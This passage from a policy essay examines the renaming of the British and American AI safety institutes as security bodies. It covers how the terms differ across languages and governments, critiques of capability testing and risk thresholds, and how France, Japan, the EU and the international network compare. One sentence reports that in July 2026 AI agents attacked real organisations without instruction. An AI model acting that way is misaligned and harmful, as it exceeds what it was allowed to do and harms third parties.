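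Both institutes spend much of their time on this middle category, so it is hard to tell from their names what they do. Opinio Juris says that both now focus only on security risks, and it defines AI security as the protection of AI models, systems and infrastructure. By that definition the claim is wrong, because most of the institutes' published tests measure what models could do to other systems. The claim is also too strong under a broader definition, because the British institute has run experiments on persuasion.

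The British institute's change of name from "Safety" to "Security" would be almost unnoticeable in Chinese. According to *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), scholars have long translated both words as *anquan*, which has led them to treat separate engineering disciplines as one. The paper uses the British case as an example of how the two words differ in English.

Even governments that share a word can mean different things by it. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, analysed policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China. They looked at which terms appeared within 15 words of each other and scored each pair with a standard measure:

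NPMI(x, y) = ln[p(x, y) / (p(x)p(y))] / −ln p(x, y)

Here p(x, y) is the share of these 15-word windows that contain both terms, and p(x) and p(y) are the shares that contain each one. A score of 0 means the terms appear together as often as they would by chance, and 1 means they always appear together.

In the European texts, "safety" was most closely tied to health (0.52) and security (0.32). In the American texts it was tied to robustness (0.38) and reliability (0.34), and in the Chinese texts *anquan* was tied to stability (0.24). Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments are regulating different things under the same vocabulary. Counting the word "safety" in official documents could therefore mislead. Their American texts include Biden's AI order, which Trump revoked in January 2025, so the results may not describe current American policy. The method also measures only how officials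 write, so it doesn't show what testers do.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make a more fundamental criticism. They write that in established safety engineering, safety means "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", so society first has to decide how much risk it will tolerate. They take their model from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and helped found risk analysis. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Starr thought that in a democracy experts should calculate the risk and leave others to decide what was acceptable.

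Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have taken over both jobs, and that they justify weak thresholds with talk of an arms race with China. They think a general capability test can't show whether a model is safe for a particular use. Aviation regulators, by contrast, certify a specific aircraft design against specific requirements. They focus mainly on military systems, where commercial secrecy about how a model works and military secrecy about its use together prevent outside scrutiny. They also repeat Khlaaf's warning about the British institute, that models with exploitable flaws weaken national security.

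Their argument about thresholds looks stronger after Trump's order of June 2026, under which the director of the National Security Agency sets a threshold for hacking ability. The threshold is classified, so the public can't debate it. But the 2025 renamings did little to cause the problem. Both institutes already relied on capability tests in 2024, when they were still called safety institutes, and they hadn't published an agreed level of tolerable risk then either.

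Capability tests also address deliberate misuse, which Starr's method handles badly. An engineer can estimate how often a valve will fail, but nobody has a reliable failure rate for a person trying to misuse a model. In April 2025, Khlaaf and Myers West called it speculative to credit models with autonomy and an ability to inflict harm. That view became harder to defend in July 2026, when AI agents attacked real organisations that nobody had told them to attack.

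### Did the security label save the institutes?

Khlaaf and Myers West think the AI industry used the word "safety" so broadly that politicians could dismiss it. They quote JD Vance's remark about "hand-wringing" and point out that the reliable power plants he wanted depend on safety engineering. If the word had become a political liability in Washington, dropping it may have been the best way to preserve the American institute's work.

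For anyone who cares mainly about whether dangerous models get tested, there is a strong case for narrowing the American institute's work if the alternative was closing it. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) cited reports that the Trump administration was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, choosing those still on probation, which usually lasts a year. The institute was only 15 months old, so it probably had many recent recruits. Its director had just left, and no law protected it from closure. It survived under a name the new administration liked and went on testing models.

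The national security label may also have helped the testers work with people who have access to secret information. A tester can't judge a chatbot's advice on making a nerve agent without help from someone who knows how to make one. NIST says that the TRAINS Taskforce of national security experts has continued to grow under the renamed center, and the center's 2026 agreements allow classified testing. In Britain, Kyle announced the institute's partnership with the defence laboratory Dstl at the same time as its new name.

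Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue more generally that a government can usually use its existing security agencies more easily than it can start an international programme, and that the rest of the world may benefit anyway. If one country protects itself by making developers stop their models from helping with biological weapons, everyone is safer. They write that states gave up biological weapons programmes for reasons of national security and only afterwards negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention. They add that relying on national security works when officials regard the danger itself as the threat, but can backfire when officials care more about beating a rival.

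Few people have argued directly that the new name helped the institute survive. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation came close when he said that the center's survival under a new name reflected "bipartisan support from lawmakers, industry groups, and the public", as MacKenzie reports. The House science committee's unanimous vote in 2026 for a bill with "Security" in the center's name fits his view. No official is known to have said that the institute would have closed under its old name.

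NIST restarted part of the American research consortium's stalled work only after removing "Safety" from the consortium's name. This is a little more evidence, but a shortage of staff could explain the delay just as well.

However, a draft press release from late May 2025 called the American body the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, so at least some officials thought the word "safety" could stay. The name Lutnick finally chose doesn't contain "security". If a label protected the center, it could as easily have been "innovation" as "security", although most of the testing tasks he gave the center were about security.

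The argument about access to classified knowledge is even weaker. The TRAINS Taskforce began in November 2024, when the American institute was still called a safety institute, and in its founding plan of 2023 Britain had already promised to draw on defence and intelligence expertise. The British institute also faced no known threat of closure, and ministers had been planning a bill to strengthen it.

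The label also did not bring the American center more money from Congress. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* calls the government's current capacity insufficient for extreme risks and proposes a larger center with its own high-security computers.

The national security label probably helped the American center survive 2025, when it was most vulnerable. But it probably also made the reported halt to publication easier.

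### France, Japan and the European Union

France put a security body in charge of its institute from the beginning. Indiplomacy reports that the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, part of the prime minister's office, leads the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) together with the government's enterprise directorate. France opened INESIA on 31 January 2025, two weeks before Kyle's speech and 11 days after Trump took office, too soon for the plan to have been much of a response to him.

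INESIA brings together four existing organisations: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the digital platform specialists at PEReN and the measurement laboratory LNE. According to LNE (2025), INESIA aims to protect national security and build public trust. LNE has carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems over more than 15 years, including language, image and robotics systems. This is mostly ordinary product testing, which is very different from checking whether a new chatbot can help build a weapon. INESIA is not known for publishing pre-release results on frontier models, so it is hard to say whether the defence secretariat has made it more secretive or INESIA simply has little to publish.

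The institute's name is weak evidence of its purpose, because the French word *sécurité*, rather like the Chinese *anquan*, covers much of what English divides between "safety" and "security". The choice of the defence secretariat is much better evidence.

Japan kept the name AI Safety Institute. Its institute has mainly published guides for companies and other testers, not results for named models, so readers cannot compare its findings on a particular model with British or American ones. It also has fewer secrets to protect, because advice on how to run a test is much less sensitive than details of a successful attack on a new model. Its guide to evaluating AI safety, first published in September 2024, covers fairness, privacy and misinformation as well as security, so Japan has kept bias on the list of things to examine.

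The European Union's AI Office has legal powers that the others lack. Under the AI Act, the European Commission, working through the office, can demand documents about a general-purpose model, evaluate the model and require its developer to restrict or withdraw it. The Act's definition of systemic risk covers public health, safety, public security and fundamental rights, so European lawmakers did not have to choose between safety and security. Developers give the office much of its information in confidence, and the public sees only part of it.

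European lawmakers created these powers through ordinary legislation. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that Biden's reporting duty for AI developers resembles requirements on pharmaceutical and aviation companies, whose products no one treats as a security threat. A government with enough votes in the legislature can get access to unreleased models by passing a law.

Guo and Zhang found that formal checks and paperwork were central to the European texts, with "conformity assessment" as the most influential term. They see this as the European way of governing AI. But in the Act these checks mainly apply to high-risk uses, such as medical devices, not to the general-purpose models that the AI Office supervises. The finding is therefore of little use for predicting how the office would examine a new frontier model.

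Three comparisons can disprove a sweeping claim but not establish a general rule. Japan's institute kept "safety" in its name despite Trump's return and the rise in hacking ability, so neither forced every government to drop the word. France gave security officials the lead without renaming a safety institute. But these bodies differ from the British and American ones in their legal powers, budgets and closeness to the companies that build the models. With so few cases and so many differences, almost any explanation will fit some of them.

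### The international network drops "safety"

The institutes also belong to an international network, whose ten members include Britain, the United States, France, Japan and the European Union. Its *Mission Statement* (2024), which the members agreed in San Francisco that November, described them as technical organisations that aimed to advance AI safety. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The trade press noticed that the new name omitted "safety", as in MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025).

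In the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, officials gave bland reasons for the network's name, saying it reflected evolving priorities and the need for the science of testing to keep up with the technology. They also announced that Britain would coordinate the network. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said its mission was to make trust "the foundation of progress".

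The turn to security doesn't explain this renaming well, because a network committed to security would presumably have put the word in its name. A simpler explanation is that the British and American members had both already dropped "safety" from their names, and everyone could agree on "measurement". American dislike of the old word may well have contributed, since the United States had removed it from its own institute's name six months earlier. No member has said so publicly.

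The network works mainly on testing methods. Its members ran the July 2025 exercise on testing AI agents. They have since met in Seoul and published a document on good practice in evaluation, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. Countries that disagree about safety can still agree on methods, such as how many times to repeat a test, and can share them without sharing their results.
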